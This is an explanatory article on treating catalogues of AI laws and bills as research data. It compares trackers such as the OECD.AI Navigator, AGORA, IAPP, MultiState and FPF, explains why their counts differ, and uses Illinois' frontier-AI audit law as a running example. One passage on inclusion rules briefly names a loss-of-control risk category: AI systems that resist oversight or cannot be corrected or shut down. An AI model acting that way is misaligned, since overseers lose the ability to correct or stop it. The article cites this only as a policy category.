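# Catalogues of AI Laws and Bills as Data for Comparing Policy Options

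## What a catalogue of AI laws records

A catalogue of AI laws is an organised collection of records about government laws, bills and policies on artificial intelligence. Intergovernmental bodies, universities, law firms and sellers of legislative data keep these catalogues, under names such as tracker, inventory, repository and archive. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator, for example, lists national AI policies by country, and AGORA, an archive run from Georgetown and Purdue universities, stores the text of AI laws with subject labels. Most people use a catalogue to look up one law, but an adviser or researcher can also treat the records as data to find out which policy options governments have tried.

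One such option is to require companies that build very powerful AI models to hire an outside auditor to check their safety practices. As of December 2026, only Illinois has enacted this requirement in the United States. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year, starting no earlier than 1 January 2028. In July, DLA Piper (2026) knew of no other US AI law with a third-party audit requirement, though Virginia had told its officials to study the idea and two members of Congress had released a draft bill that would require audits nationally. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that Illinois and New York largely followed, does not require audits.

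A list of names gives little basis for advice. A government considering the same rule would want to know which companies it covers, who counts as independent, what the auditor examines and who sees the result. The Illinois text specifies all four. The rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

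The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the Act's duties, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework, not whether the model is safe. Trade groups such as NetChoice called the requirement premature because nobody yet certifies auditors for this work and there are no agreed standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) responds that a compliance check is modest enough to be workable by 2028. The Center concedes, however, that an auditor has almost nothing to verify if a company promises only that it "may" consult outside experts. A catalogue entry of "audit: yes" would not show what the audit covers, whether it is workable, or how much it depends on the wording of the company's promises.

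### Kinds of instrument

An instrument is one governance document. A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted. A bill is a proposed statute, and nobody has to obey it, however detailed it is. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* also provides for third-party audits of large developers, but it is a separate bill from the one that became law.

In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers given to it by a statute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, gives the state's Department of Financial Services such powers. Developers' duties there could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature. In the European Union, a regulation is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state.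 The EU AI Act is an example. A catalogue that lists both kinds under "regulation" therefore mixes agency rules with legislation.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the executive branch, and a successor can revoke it. This happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls "now-defunct". Guidance sets out how an authority reads a law or what it recommends. A strategy states a government's aims and spending plans. A voluntary commitment is a promise by companies, and it can later become law. For example, in the findings of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all with consistent or sufficient information. The bill made the frameworks compulsory.

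Binding law imposes duties that the state can enforce. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Guidance, strategies and voluntary commitments carry no such penalties, and they make up much of what catalogues contain. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in the jurisdictions they studied, all outside the United States and China, were in binding law. Legal force is worth recording for each rule because a binding statute can also contain voluntary provisions. Under the Illinois Act, for instance, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with models below its size limit.

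### How a bill becomes law, and what its status means

In an American legislature, a member introduces a bill and the leadership sends it to a committee, where most bills stop. If the committee releases it, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. Once both have passed the same text, the bill goes to the governor, or in Congress to the president, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can usually override a veto with a larger majority. The New York State Senate's page for *Senate Bill S3005B* (2025) shows these stages in order, from "Introduced" to "Signed By Governor".

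Catalogues summarize each instrument's progress as a status. A draft is a text that nobody has formally filed, while an introduced bill has a number and a sponsor. A passed bill has been approved by the legislature (some trackers use the word after one chamber's vote), and a signed bill has become law. A law in force has taken effect, and an amended instrument has a changed text. Bills fail when the executive vetoes them, they expire or their sponsors withdraw them. In 2025 American states considered well over 1,000 AI-related bills and enacted a little over 100 laws, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A tracker may list bills and laws side by side, as Sidley did in October 2026 with a Pennsylvania advertising law that the governor had just signed and a gambling bill that a representative had introduced the day before.

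Dates need the same care. The Illinois Act began on 24 January 2025 as SB 315, a bill on an unrelated subject. On 19 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with rules for frontier AI (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May. A stored copy of LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists it at that point as "Enrolled", with "75% progression", which measures the steps completed, not the chance that the governor will sign. The legislature sent the bill to the governor on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and he signed it on 6 July. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later.

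The introduction date in BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* is sixteen months earlier than the date frontier AI entered the bill, so anyone relying on it would conclude that Illinois began working on the subject too early. A count by title would also be wrong. Edly-Allen had already introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) in February under the same title as the eventual law, so Illinois would appear to have two Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Acts.

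A law's text can change after the governor signs it, as happened with New York's RAISE Act. The bill, which BillTrack50 traces from March 2025, originally included an outside audit, but MultiState reports that an amendment removed it. The legislature passed the bill in June, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, a New York practice known as a chapter amendment. In January MultiState identified the rewrite as Assembly bill A 9449. The Assembly then substituted the Senate's twin bill, S. 8828, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to the action log in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. S. 8828 repealed the December text and replaced it. A record reading "signed, December 2025" therefore describes rules that are no longer law, and the rewrite would appear to have stalled to anyone who searched only for A 9449.

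In the European Union, the European Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend it until they agree on one text. No president signs or vetoes it. The law enters into force after publication, but its articles can start to apply months or years later. The AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, and its articles apply from staggered dates. A useful record of an EU or Illinois law therefore needs one date for the law and a separate date for each duty.

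### Jurisdiction, instrument and provision

A catalogue can describe the same law at three levels of detail. The table uses an invented state, Arden, and an invented law.

| Level | What the record holds | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Arden: has an AI law; 6 AI instruments in all | Has Arden legislated on AI? |
| Instrument | Arden Advanced Models Act: statute; signed 3 May 2026; in force 1 January 2027; subjects: audit, transparency | When did Arden enact a law that mentions audits? |
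| Provision | Section 7: developers with over $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 | Who must hire an auditor, how often and from when? |
| Provision | Incident reporting: none found after a reader checked every section | Does the Act make developers report accidents? |

Jurisdiction records are useful for maps and headline counts. Instrument records can show how fast governments legislate and by what means. Answering the audit question requires records of individual provisions, which many catalogues lack. Schwab and colleagues observe that broad inventories such as the OECD's often record which instruments a country has and their status, but not what duties they impose, on whom, or with what force.

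The New York and Illinois laws both require, in nearly identical words, that a large developer's framework describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Only the Illinois law, in section 10(d), also requires the developer to hire an auditor. A search for "third parties" finds both laws, and an instrument-level label such as "third-party assessment" could fit both. Someone has to read the sections to tell whether a law requires a developer to carry out a practice or only to describe it.

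The last row of the table is a confirmed absence, which means that someone completed a search and found no such rule. A blank field can mean either that the law has no such rule or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues therefore record confirmed absences as data, which lets researchers say that a government left an option out.

Some catalogues use another unit. Digital Policy Alert, which logs changes in digital policy, splits the Illinois law by type of rule. It classifies *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* as "Testing requirement", and two records of the bill's adoption, both for the same day, as "Cybersecurity regulation" and "Organisational requirement". This is a sensible way to follow policy areas, but adding up the records would count one statute three times.

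### Compute, and why some models have their own laws

The Illinois audit duty applies only to developers of frontier models, which the Act defines by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. The threshold in Illinois, New York and California is 10^26 operations. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would take roughly four months.

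The EU's AI Act starts from a wider class, the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The Act presumes that a GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The American statutes call much the same broad class foundation models, and define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In ordinary speech, "frontier" means at or near the most capable, so a GPAI model need not be a frontier model.

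Earlier AI policy mostly regulated uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. That approach works poorly when one model has thousands of uses. Schwab and colleagues note that a model acquires its dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, in training, and that every product built on it inherits them. Examining a single application does not reveal these abilities. The G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 was the first multilateral instrument to define its scope as the most advanced systems, and the AI Act followed in 2024.

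Compute was a convenient measure for setting thresholds. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, outsiders can check the amount afterwards, and for years more compute reliably meant a more capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look through evaluations.

The compute filter now catches too many models and misses some capable ones. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 will exceed the EU's by the end of 2028. Better training methods also produce strong models below the threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations,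 including some that advanced the state of the art. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone can miss capable models and that Anthropic has favoured 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Illinois can thus require a company to have an annual audit because of one very large model, even if most of its releases fall outside the framework that the auditor checks. A dataset should therefore record the number in each law as well as the word "frontier".

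### From catalogue to dataset

Answering the audit question with data takes five steps. The researcher first chooses a source, since a bill tracker, a law firm's monitor and an academic archive cover different places and stages of lawmaking. The second step is to set the scope by deciding whether to include bills and guidance or only statutes, and how to handle a budget or defence act that has three AI sections among hundreds. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains that AGORA, for instance, splits such packages into separate records.

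Coders then read each text and record who must do what, from when and with what penalty, following a codebook of written definitions and rules. To check the results, a second person codes the same text, and they consult the official version wherever the two coders disagree. Comparison makes sense only after these steps. Once someone has read all three state laws in full, the audit column shows a duty in Illinois starting in 2028 and confirmed absences in California and New York.

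## Choosing a catalogue and reading its totals

A researcher choosing a catalogue needs to know its rule for what to include. Differences between these rules largely explain why one organisation counted 210 state AI bills in 2025 and another counted 1,208.

### The OECD.AI Policy Navigator

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has collected information on national AI policies since 2019. It launched a website for this, the AI Policy Observatory, and announced a partnership with the European Commission (Digital Watch, *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*). The site's policy database carried both institutions' names. By March 2025 it held over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU, according to the OECD's regularly updated page *National AI policies & strategies* (2021). In July 2025 the OECD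 replaced the database with the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN). In its launch announcement, the OECD said the Navigator held over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations.

Each government appoints national contact points to report its policies. They supply many of the entries, and OECD analysts add and correct others. For the old database, contact points filled in an online survey about which bodies coordinate AI policy, which policies carry out the OECD's recommendations, and which deal with ethical problems such as safety and accountability. They assigned each policy at least one of 25 types of instrument, choosing the nearest if none fitted. Under OECD guidance from 2023, a government initiative qualified if it mentioned AI or a related field, so a data protection law that mentioned automated decisions could be included.

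Self-reporting probably captures policies that an outsider would struggle to find, but it makes coverage depend on how much time each government spends on reporting. Users have had to correct the data. Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, used the Navigator to map European AI policy and added missing policies by hand. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* used the earlier database and removed blank entries and duplicates, including a second copy of Argentina's national AI plan.

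An initiative can be almost anything a government does about AI. The OECD's page *Artificial Intelligence Act (AI ACT)* lists the EU's main AI law alongside a supercomputing partnership, a growth-capital fund and model contract clauses for public buyers. The Navigator also has an entry for itself. The OECD (2025) classes it as an active, non-binding initiative that began in 2019, and its overview reads "To be determined". The figure of 1,300 therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI laws exist.

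Each entry has a summary and fields for category, initiative type, status, start year, whether the instrument is binding, and which of the OECD's AI Principles it serves. The binding field is the most useful for legal research because it can distinguish statutes from voluntary commitments. The OECD entry for Canada's voluntary code, for instance, is marked "Non-binding" and "Active", with a start year of 2023.

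The entry for the EU AI Office, which an OECD analyst added in July 2026, shows the limits of this information. According to the OECD (2026) overview, the European Commission set up the Office in January 2024 to supervise companies that provide GPAI models. The Office can request evaluations of a model and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The entry's fields list the Office as an active coordination body with a start year of 2004, evidently a typing error for 2024. A chart of AI bodies by start year would therefore place the Office two decades too early. The "Binding" field is blank.

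This entry gives the enforcer of the EU's rules on GPAI models, the parties they are enforced against, and the maximum fine. It omits what a provider must do to avoid the fine, and from what date. Filtering would not help, since the Navigator has no field for a duty, the party that owes it or the day it starts to apply. Even the dates of a whole law can be hard to record, because there is only one field for the start year. According to the OECD (2026) entry on South Korea's AI Basic Act, the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024 and it took effect in January 2026.

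For the audit question, the Navigator can supply a list of binding instruments to read in each country. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes a separate tool, now in testing, that suggests policy examples to governments.

### AGORA

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosts AGORA through its Emerging Technology Observatory. A lab at Purdue University helps find and label documents, and teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon are joining. CSET says the collection contains more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards.

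Anyone can download the Emerging Technology Observatory's full *AGORA Dataset* (2026) from Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Version 1.30.0, a 37-megabyte file, was released on 16 June 2026. Because versions are numbered, a researcher can cite the exact data behind a finding and someone else can repeat the work. The Navigator is a live website, so the OECD (2025) asks users to cite the date they viewed it, and an entry may have changed by the time a reader checks.

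The download consists of four tables and a folder of texts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes the tables column by column. The documents table has one row per document, with its name, issuing authority, official link, dates and status, and a true-or-false column for each subject label. The segments table has one row per passage, with its text, a summary and its own labels. Two smaller tables describe the issuing authorities and the thematic collections that staff sort the documents into.

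The segments table makes AGORA the better source for the audit question. An analyst can search the passages for "audit", or filter them by label, and read only those that match. But a segment is a stretch of text, often a section or subsection, and may contain several duties or only part of one. No column records who must hire the auditor or by when.

Several columns need care:

- **Status.** AGORA has three values: proposed, enacted and defunct. "Enacted" includes laws that have yet to take effect, and "defunct" has to serve both for a bill that died and for a law that a legislature repealed.
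- **Public or private sector.** The documentation names one column "Primarily applies to the public sector", then defines TRUE as meaning the private sector or civil society. It is worth checking a few familiar laws before filtering on it.
- **Review.** A language model drafts the summaries, and a flag marks those that no person has reviewed. Other columns show whether an annotator and then a second reader have finished with a record.
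- **Text.** The stored texts are unofficial copies and may be out of date. This is a real risk with a rewritten law like New York's RAISE Act.

AGORA's coverage is far better for the US federal government than for anywhere else. The project aims to include all federal laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, and all executive orders, if they directly address AI. New documents should appear within a few months. Staff add other federal agency documents when these attract wide interest. They collect state and foreign documents "ad hoc", and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that these are "not necessarily comprehensive or representative".

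A researcher can therefore use AGORA to estimate what share of AI bills in Congress since 2020 mention audits. The same calculation for states or foreign countries would mostly reflect which documents the staff happened to collect. Finding no French audit law in AGORA is weak evidence that France has none. The team's next priorities are newly enacted state laws, Chinese central government documents and major corporate commitments.

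### Trackers of US state bills

For state bills, researchers mostly rely on organisations that follow legislatures for their own members, clients or readers. The bills each organisation includes depend largely on whom it serves.

The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, keeps the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), a chart of laws and bills that apply to private organisations across industries. The chart leaves out bills on government use, task forces and single sectors, so New York City's law on automated hiring tools is absent. In March 2026 only eight signed laws nationwide met its criteria. Twelve columns cover kinds of duty, including assessments, training, registration and third-party review. A number in each cell shows whether the duty falls on developers, on deployers (organisations that use an AI system) or on distributors.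 This grid is close to what a policy analyst needs, and none of the other state trackers described here offers it.

The chart's columns are broad, however. One combines explanations of automated decisions with reports of AI incidents, which are quite different duties. The IAPP's *US state AI legislation* acknowledges that if a bill has separate rules for generative AI and for automated decisions, the chart does not show which rule applies to which technology. The chart also goes out of date quickly. The March edition has twelve entries for Illinois but omits SB 315, which later became the audit law and at that time still dealt with an unrelated subject.

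The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff, keeps a much longer list. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that NCSL counted 86 bills focused on the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025, when all fifty states had such bills.

MultiState tracks legislation for hundreds of paying clients, and its AI list combines their many interests. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), "AI-related" includes study committees, budget items for AI education, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition as well as generative AI. This breadth suits clients who would rather see an irrelevant bill than miss a relevant one, but it also produces very large totals. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives final figures of 1,208 bills introduced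 and 144 enacted.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit organisation in Washington, counted 210 bills likely to change what companies have to do, across 42 states (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025, *The State of State AI*). It left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. It included bills on government use of AI if the rules would probably reach companies that sell to the state.

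Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts laws but not failed bills. For its yearly report on AI trends, it searches the websites of all fifty legislatures and includes any law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". By that test, states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, according to its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A phrase search is easy to repeat, which helps in a series that goes back to 2016. But a budget that uses the phrase once counts as much as California's SB 53, and a law on "deepfakes" or "synthetic content" that never uses it is left out. Gluck and colleagues found that some states write their rules in those terms.

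Stanford HAI also ranks the G20 countries by the number of AI laws they passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States leads with 25, South Korea has 17 and China has one. A count of legislation leaves out rules made by regulators, such as the mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content that Chinese regulators completed in March 2025, which the same report includes in its timeline. The ranking also has no row for the European Union, whose AI Act binds France, Germany and Italy.

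The data for that ranking come from Digital Policy Alert, which has two records for SB 53, one listing it as a testing requirement and the other as worker protection. Stanford counts such a law once, so Stanford's totals would not match a count of the records.

### Why the 2025 totals differ

Other organisations have published counts for 2025. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, tracked nearly 600 bills, while *How different states are approaching AI* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, counts 260. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives a figure for enacted laws. The table compares these with the counts above and shows the share enacted, calculated from each organisation's own numbers.

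| Who counted | Counted up to | Bills introduced | Bills enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues, for FPF | October 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Brookings | 27 June 2025 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% |
| Transparency Coalition | Late October 2025 | Nearly 600 | 73 | About 12% |
| MultiState | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Stanford HAI | End of 2025 | Not counted | 150 | – |
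| Tech Policy Press | End of 2025 | – | 159 | – |

Most of the gap between FPF's and MultiState's totals comes from the subjects they include. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 restrict the making and sharing of deepfakes. Many of these punish the person who misuses an AI tool and place no duty on the company that built it. Other laws in MultiState's total set rules for how public agencies use AI, create study groups or allow tests of self-driving cars. Only 28 of the 144 put a duty on private developers or deployers, which is close to FPF's 20.

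The two lists still differ. MultiState's list of private-sector duties includes a Nebraska law on algorithms that deny health care claims but omits Connecticut's SB 1295, while FPF's list of enacted bills does the reverse. Counts that share the label "private sector" aren't necessarily comparable either, since NCSL's total under that heading was 589 and FPF's was 210.

How bills are counted adds to the difference. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills when introduced but as one law if enacted, so its total of 1,208 bills represents fewer distinct proposals.

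The cut-off date can change which state and party appear most active, as well as the total number of laws. In late June, Brookings found that Texas had passed the most AI laws. Stanford's figures for the full year put California first with 20 and Texas second with 12, because California's governor signs many bills in September and October. Gluck and colleagues found that Republicans had introduced nearly three-quarters of the enacted bills before the California signings, and about 41 percent after them.

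### What share of bills became law

FPF's narrow count and MultiState's broad count give similar enactment rates, 9.5 percent and 11.9 percent. Both rates need correcting before they can support the conclusion that about one AI bill in ten becomes law, however one defines an AI bill.

FPF called a bill "enacted" once both chambers had passed it, even if the governor had not signed. Of the 20 bills it counted this way, 11 were law when the report came out, or 5 percent of the 210, and nine were waiting for a governor. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers five states, lists two of those nine as vetoed, California's AB 1064 on children's chatbots and SB 11 on digital replicas. So at most 18 of the 20, or 8.6 percent of the 210, can have become law.

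The two numbers in FPF's fraction also cover different sets of bills. About 30 percent of the 210 bills concerned government use of AI, but the 20 enacted bills exclude any that dealt solely with that subject. (The report's introduction describes most of the enacted bills as government measures, but the bills it names fit the narrower definition in its endnotes.) Without the government bills, roughly 147 remain, and 18 out of 147 is about 12 percent. FPF's rates within categories are higher still, up to 26 percent for bills on liability and accountability. These rates cannot be added or averaged because one law can belong to several categories, as SB 53 does.

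MultiState's rate has different problems. Double-counting New York's twin bills makes it too low. The total of enacted laws also includes two Virginia bills that the governor signed in 2024, because they belonged to the 2025 session. More seriously, most states run two-year sessions, so a bill from 2025 could still pass in 2026, but a rate for 2025 alone counts every such bill as a failure. It would be better to wait until a session closes and then count how many of its bills became law.

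Comparing years calls for similar caution, because the share of bills enacted can fall while the number of laws rises. By MultiState's count, states enacted 99 of 634 AI bills in 2024, or 15.6 percent. In 2025 they enacted 45 percent more AI laws, but the share fell to 11.9 percent because the number of bills rose by 91 percent. The lower share therefore doesn't show that legislators had become more reluctant. AI bills are also not unusually likely to fail, since MultiState puts the average enactment rate for all state bills at under 15 percent.

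### Totals for 2026

States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, which counts another 28 laws on data centres separately. The 109 laws are about 10 percent fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. The total for all of 2025, 159, is not a fair comparison because it includes 38 laws enacted in the second half of the year.

Even so, introductions were rising. Longterm Wiki, summarising MultiState's tracker, gives 1,561 bills in 45 states by March 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Dividing 109 by 1,561 would not give an enactment rate, because the two figures come from different organisations with different rules.

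Lists of enacted laws can overcount too. In August 2026, Steptoe listed four entries under enacted legislation for the five states it covers. Two of them, the RAISE Act of December 2025 and the bill that replaced it, should count as one law.

### Matching a catalogue to a question

| Research question | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries have an AI strategy, agency or binding AI law? | OECD.AI Policy Navigator | Missing and duplicate entries; start years; blank "Binding" fields |
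| How many AI bills in Congress since 2020 mention audits? | AGORA, segments table | Unreviewed summaries; the official text of each match |
| Which state bills would make AI developers accept outside review? | IAPP tracker | Date of the edition; later amendments; laws for single sectors, which it omits |
| Which state laws of 2025 put duties on companies? | MultiState's list of private-sector mandates, then Gluck and colleagues | Differences between the lists; bills that governors vetoed |
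| Is state lawmaking on AI speeding up? | MultiState for bills, Stanford HAI for laws | Same source and same cut-off date in each year; twin bills |
| When did one law pass each stage, and which policy areas does it touch? | Digital Policy Alert | Several records for the same law |
| Who must hire an auditor, from when, and with what penalty? | Any of these, to find the law | The official text, section by section |

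## Deciding which documents belong in the dataset

Anyone building a dataset needs a rule for which documents to include. FPF counted 210 bills and MultiState counted 1,208 because they used different rules. A good rule leads two people who read the same document to the same decision about including it. Two published rules, one broad and one narrow, show what this involves.

### AGORA's rule and its hard cases

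AGORA's screeners include a document if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. Screeners must judge what counts as direct and substantive, so Arnold and colleagues give them some working rules.

Whether a document deals with AI "substantively" depends on its operative text, the part that has practical effect. A bill that mentions AI only in its "findings of Congress" doesn't qualify, nor does a regulation that mentions it only in the agency's explanatory notes. The distinction also matters when coding laws that plainly qualify. In the opening findings of S. 8828, the 2026 rewrite of New York's RAISE Act, legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Someone coding from those findings would record a general duty of care, but no later section of the New York State Senate text creates one.

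A law on machine learning, machine autonomy or algorithmic decisions can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence". This rule catches laws that Stanford HAI's phrase search misses, but the list is harder to reproduce because it depends on individual readings. One annotator screens each document, consulting colleagues in difficult cases, while two people work on the labels of every document included. With one screener, colleagues are unlikely to notice a wrongly rejected document. Arnold and colleagues hoped to have two people screen each document once they had the staff.

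The word "directly" excludes laws that predate modern machine learning, even if they are broad enough to cover AI. The dataset therefore leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial and other discrimination in the United States, but includes federal regulations and guidance documents that apply the Act to discriminatory AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory explains that there is no clear limit to which older laws are relevant to AI, and that people can dispute whether any particular law applies.

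This exclusion affects every finding about gaps. An employer that uses a biased hiring program can break civil rights law even in a state that has never legislated on AI. So even if AGORA had collected every state's documents, finding none on bias for a given state would show only that the state had no AI-specific rule, not that biased AI was lawful there.

A law on autonomous vehicles can qualify because it deals with machine autonomy, and AGORA contains several such laws. Inclusion depends on the operative text, so a statute setting conditions for driverless cars on public roads would qualify, but a transport budget that mentions them as a future trend would not. Including vehicle laws changes what the totals mean, since a count of "AI testing requirements" could include rules for road tests. AGORA labels documents by field of application, so a researcher interested in frontier models can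 filter out transport.

The annual National Defense Authorization Act is harder to classify. It sets defence policy and is mostly unrelated to AI, but recent versions have AI provisions scattered through them. AGORA's staff call such a law a "package" and turn each distinct AI portion, usually a section or subsection, into a separate document. This keeps hundreds of pages on subjects such as ships and pay out of the archive. But an act with eight AI sections could become eight documents with the same date and status, and a chart of enacted documents would then count one law eight times. The published tables have no column for the parent act, so a researcher who wants to count laws would need to add one and count each parent once.

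### A narrower test for general-purpose AI

For their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues wanted only rules that bear on general-purpose AI. They first chose which places to cover, settling on the EU and nineteen countries and territories that host no frontier developer. They selected these to represent different regions, and partly for the languages the five researchers could read. France and Canada only just qualify, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but outside estimates put those models below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. They warn that the sample is not representative, so their finding that 22 percent of provisions are in binding law applies only to these twenty jurisdictions. The figure for all countries could be quite different.

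The researchers used the OECD.AI Policy Navigator and UNESCO's country profiles on AI ethics and governance for an overview. They then searched official gazettes, where governments publish new laws, as well as statute databases, decrees, and the websites of ministries and regulators responsible for AI. They used the same search terms everywhere and checked every instrument against its authoritative text. They did not accept news reports or law firm summaries as sources. This takes much longer than downloading a catalogue, but it avoids copying the catalogue's blank fields and wrong dates.

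Each candidate document then went through an eight-step decision flow. After confirming the jurisdiction, the researcher asks whether the text defines general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class, such as generative AI. A document that does so is relevant. One that doesn't can still qualify through a provision on any of four subjects:

- assessing systemic risk
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them
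- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

To be included, a provision has to respond to a risk specific to general-purpose AI. A rule about AI in general does not qualify just because it mentions a new model as background. A law written in technology-neutral language qualifies only if it targets a harm such as voice cloning and expressly extends its rules to AI-generated material.

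Most documents must also direct somebody to do something, which excludes lists of good practice and purely descriptive reports. National strategies and white papers are exempt, and their content is coded as aspirational. The last steps are to remove instruments that have expired or been wholly replaced, classify the legal form of the rest and record the decision. Uncertain cases go to the research lead, who clarifies the rule instead of making an exception for one document.

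A document passes the relevance test automatically if it addresses either of two kinds of risk. The first is loss of control, which covers systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, that resist oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. The second is AI giving significant help towards developing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Schwab and colleagues reason that these dangers come with advanced general abilities, not with narrow systems. The researcher checks for these risks before asking whether a provision is specific to general-purpose AI, because otherwise they might set aside a law about "AI" in general without reaching its one clause on shutting systems down. The document must still pass the other steps, so an expired law on AI and bioweapons is excluded.

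A provision on any other risk, such as cyberattacks, has to be tied to general-purpose AI in some other way. The dataset therefore slightly overrepresents weapons and loss of control, and comparisons of how often governments address different risks should allow for that.

This test gives different results for AGORA's hard cases. A driverless-car statute would normally fail because a driving system is narrow. Guidance on discrimination by AI systems in general would fail too. Schwab and colleagues excluded the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, because it addresses AI systems at large and covers neither of the two automatic risks. Counts of "AI laws" from AGORA and from this mapping are therefore not directly comparable.

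An inclusion rule can also produce a finding by itself. Twelve of the 101 instruments in the mapping qualified only because they define a sub-class such as generative AI, often by what it produces. Those twelve could have created one of the study's main findings, that governments regulate the outputs and uses of AI more than the underlying models. Schwab and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, which removed 12 percent of the provisions found, and the pattern became clearer. The same check is worth doing for any dataset with a debatable category. A list of rejected documents, with reasons, is also useful. The team published twelve worked examples of rejections, each showing the step at which the document failed.

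### When a search finds nothing

Schwab and colleagues recorded a confirmed absence only after a researcher had examined every type of source for that jurisdiction, an outside expert had received the resulting report, and no one had identified a further instrument. If the search fell short, the entry read "coverage uncertain" until someone investigated further or two researchers validated it. Confirmed absences make up 205 of the 587 provision records, so leaving those fields blank would have lost about a third of the dataset's information. South Africa's entries are all absences. The only candidate there, a draft national AI policy, was withdrawn in April 2026.

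A policy can be missing from the dataset because of how the study defines it. To count as evaluation, a provision must say who does the checking and what they examine. A law that ordered yearly audits without saying what the auditors must examine would not qualify, so the dataset could show no evaluation duty in a country that does require audits. Similarly, a duty to report near-misses does not count as incident reporting, because the study's definition requires that serious harm occurred. A researcher studying audits would have to search again with a looser definition before telling a government that nobody else had required them.

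The need to confirm absences is also why the mapping leaves out defence and national security. Many AI laws exempt military systems, and governments often do not publish their separate rules for them. A researcher who found no such rules could not tell whether a country lacked them or kept them secret. The findings therefore cover only civilian governance. AGORA's staff can include sections of the defence authorisation act because Congress publishes it. But combining AGORA's American records with this mapping's foreign ones would make the United States look unusually focused on military AI, because only AGORA covers it.

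### Companion bills, translations and amendments

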